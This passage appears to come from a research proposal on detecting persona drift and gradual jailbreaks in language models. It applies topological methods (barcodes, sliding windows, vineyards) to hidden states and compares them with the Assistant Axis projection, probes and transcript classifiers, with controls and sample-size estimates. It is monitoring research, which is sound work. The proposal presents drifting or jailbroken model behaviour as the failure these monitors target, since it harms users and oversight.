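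Jiang and colleagues divide the entropy by its largest possible value, which removes the most direct effect of length. They also use the average bar length, which also depends on the number of tokens. If T tokens fill a region with k independent directions, the distance between neighbours is roughly proportional to T^(−1/k). Reducing the number of tokens from 300 to 100 then lengthens the average bar by 73 percent for k = 2 and by 12 percent for k = 10.

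Taking the same number of tokens from every reply is a better correction, but the choice of tokens matters. The first 100 tokens cover only the opening of a reply. A random 100 from a long reply are farther apart in the text than 100 consecutive tokens from a short one, so the long reply may look more spread out. A change would be more convincing if it appeared with both methods.

### Sliding windows along one conversation

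Because a barcode ignores the order of its points, a researcher who wants to use the order has to build it into the points. Perea and Harer (2013), in *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, do this by turning each stretch of a series into a single point:

SW(t) = (f(t), f(t + τ), …, f(t + Mτ)).

Each point contains M + 1 readings, spaced τ apart.

Suppose a model's projection on the Assistant Axis, measured from its average, is 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 over eight turns. Single values lie on a line, so they can't form a loop. Pairs of consecutive values (M = 1, τ = 1) are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0), and then the same points again. These four points are the corners of a square, which gives an H1 bar from 1.41 to 2. The loop reflects the repeated cycle. Rearranging the turns as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1 removes the loop, so the result depends on order. But reversing the turns only mirrors the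 square, so the barcode stays the same.

The window length also has to suit the length of the cycle. Pairs of values two turns apart are (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, 0), (−1, 1) and so on, which all lie on one line, so the loop disappears. Perea and Harer show that, for a cosine wave, the loop is roundest when a window of several readings spans about one full cycle. Nobody knows how long a cycle of persona changes would be, or whether such cycles exist, so a study would have to try several window lengths and correct for the number tried.

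Fifteen turns are probably too few for Perea and Harer's method. They tested it on artificial signals with 50 time points, smoothed each signal with a seven-point moving average, and fitted a curve to estimate values between the points. Without the steps that reduce noise, the results were considerably worse. A 15-turn conversation would yield only nine complete seven-turn averages.

Sliding windows also miss steady drift. Perea and Harer subtract each window's average before computing the barcode, so if the projection falls by 1 every turn, the windows (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0) all become (0.5, −0.5). Without the subtraction, the windows lie on a line, which has no loop either. The method can therefore help test whether a model repeatedly leaves its default character and returns, but not whether it gradually drifts away. In Perea and Harer's tests, though, it did less well on cosines, with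 or without a trend, than the Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a standard way to find cycles.

Even a test for cycles needs to compare the loops it finds with those from suitable random series. *TimeCycle*, a method for finding daily cycles in gene activity, makes its random series by shuffling the steps between successive measurements, so each one changes at the same pace as the real series. The series above has three steps of +1 and four of −1. Putting the rises first gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, which rises and falls only once. Yet its consecutive pairs form two loops, each with a bar from 1.41 to 2, the same as the loop from the repeated cycle. With eight turns and windows of two, we therefore can't use the longest bar to distinguish a cycle from a single excursion. A comparison that shuffled the turns instead of the steps could have missed this problem.

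### Vineyards

Like zigzag persistence, a vineyard follows individual loops from one snapshot to the next. *Vines and Vineyards by Updating Persistence in Linear Time* (Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Morozov, 2006) builds one by assuming that the data change gradually between snapshots. Each bar becomes a point with its birth and death as coordinates. The point's path as the data change is a vine, and the vines together form a vineyard. A vine records a feature's birth and death scales at every moment, while a bar in zigzag persistence records only how long the feature exists.

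Suppose a researcher asks a model the same four questions after each of three turns, and the model's four internal states form a rhombus each time. The longer diagonal stays at 2 from turn to turn, while the shorter one shrinks.

| Turn | Shorter diagonal | Side | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 to 2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.12 | none |

The loop appears when the sides connect and disappears when the shorter diagonal connects. Its vine moves from (1.41, 2) to (1.28, 1.6) and ends when the diagonal becomes shorter than the side. If all distances change at a constant rate between turns, the vine ends about 73 percent of the way from turn 2 to turn 3. That moment has little meaning for a language model, since nothing in the conversation corresponds to it.

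Cohen-Steiner and colleagues applied vineyards to 201 snapshots from a simulation of a small protein folding, with 23 amino acids. One H1 feature lasted from snapshot 66 to snapshot 178, but its bar was sometimes so short that keeping only long bars would have missed it at some snapshots. Filtering by bar length could be a mistake in dialogue too, where a small loop that lasts for many turns could matter more than a large one that appears once.

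They also warn that most time series have too few snapshots to identify features by simply matching bars between neighbouring barcodes. Interpolation avoids this matching but requires the same points in every snapshot. This is a problem for conversations because each turn adds new tokens. The repeated questions in the example provide points that stay the same, as long as the researcher asks them in a separate copy of the conversation each time so that they don't affect later turns.

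Ding and colleagues already use a similar layout to measure behaviour, asking 25 questions at each of 12 positions in their coding session. Recording the hidden states of open models as they answer would give a vineyard with 25 points in each of 12 snapshots. The behavioural results could also be used to check the barcodes. The average loss of assistant-like manner over the 12 positions ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points across models, so a barcode that tracks drift should change most in the models whose replies changed most.

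### Controls

The study needs a definition of drift that doesn't depend on hidden states. If "drifted" meant a low projection on the Assistant Axis, the axis would detect drift perfectly by definition. Ratings of the replies would avoid this, provided that the raters don't see the measurements. Five controls would then deal with the most likely false positives:

- Shuffle the recorded turns within each conversation, and for paths also shuffle the steps between turns. A result that stays the same doesn't depend on the order of the conversation.
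- Give the model the latest message without its history, followed by the same reply, and compute the barcode again. If the barcode stays the same, the history had no visible effect on it.
- Match drifted and undrifted conversations by topic, turn number and reply length.
- Keep whole conversations out of the training data for testing.
- Test on an unseen kind of drift, for example by training on therapy-like conversations and testing on philosophical ones or on gradual jailbreaks.

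The control without history is probably the hardest to pass, since the regression by Lu and colleagues suggests that the latest message largely determines a reply's position on the Assistant Axis. If removing the history does change the barcode, researchers should also replace it with unrelated filler of the same length, because any long context might have the same effect.

Researchers should also choose the layer, the tokens and the barcode summary before seeing the results, because how well barcodes did in Kaleche's tests depended largely on the summary used. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* proposes something similar for training, with a structure fixed in advance and a separate check against behaviour.

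### The measurements topology has to beat

The barcodes should be compared with three other methods, using the same states from the same conversations or batches. For persona drift, the most important of these is the projection on the Assistant Axis. For jailbreaks and other changes, it is a probe refitted on long conversations. The third method measures the distance from the cloud's centroid, its average point, to the centroid of ordinary replies, along with the cloud's spread.

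The comparison should also include a classifier that reads only the transcript. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* shows why it helps to test methods together as well as separately. A model that used only the geometry of a dialogue's text embeddings picked the better of two dialogues 68.2 percent of the time, and a language model that read the full transcripts did so 70.0 percent of the time. Combining them raised accuracy to 80.2 percent, so each had information that the other lacked. If barcodes are likewise judged by what they add to all the other methods combined, a barcode could pass even if it only matches the Assistant Axis when each is tested alone, or fail even if it does slightly better.

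Detecting a small improvement requires many test conversations. With 50 drifted and 50 undrifted conversations, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.014. Comparing two methods on the same conversations is somewhat more precise, but detecting an improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 would probably still take several hundred conversations of each kind.

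### Which view each outcome would favour

The table is a proposal, since none of these results exists yet. A measurement "adds information" if adding it to the rivals improves predictions on held-out conversations.

| Possible outcome | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| H1 bars add information, including for an unseen kind of drift, and random clouds with the same covariance don't reproduce the effect | Topology |
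| H0 bars add information but H1 bars don't | Mostly ordinary distances, since H0 measures the gaps between neighbouring states |
| The Assistant Axis or a refitted probe does as well as all the measurements combined, including on unseen drift | A few directions |
| Projections and probes fail on unseen drift, but centroid distance and spread still detect it | Ordinary distances |
| Barcodes stay the same while the projection and the behaviour change | A few directions, because the whole cloud has probably shifted |
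| Sliding windows show loops that disappear when the steps are shuffled or the history is removed | Topology, but for recurring cycles and not for steady drift |
| Barcodes change just as much without the history, or with filler in its place | None, because the change comes from the latest message or the length of the context |
| A classifier that reads only the transcript does as well as all the measurements combined | None, because hidden states add nothing to the prediction |
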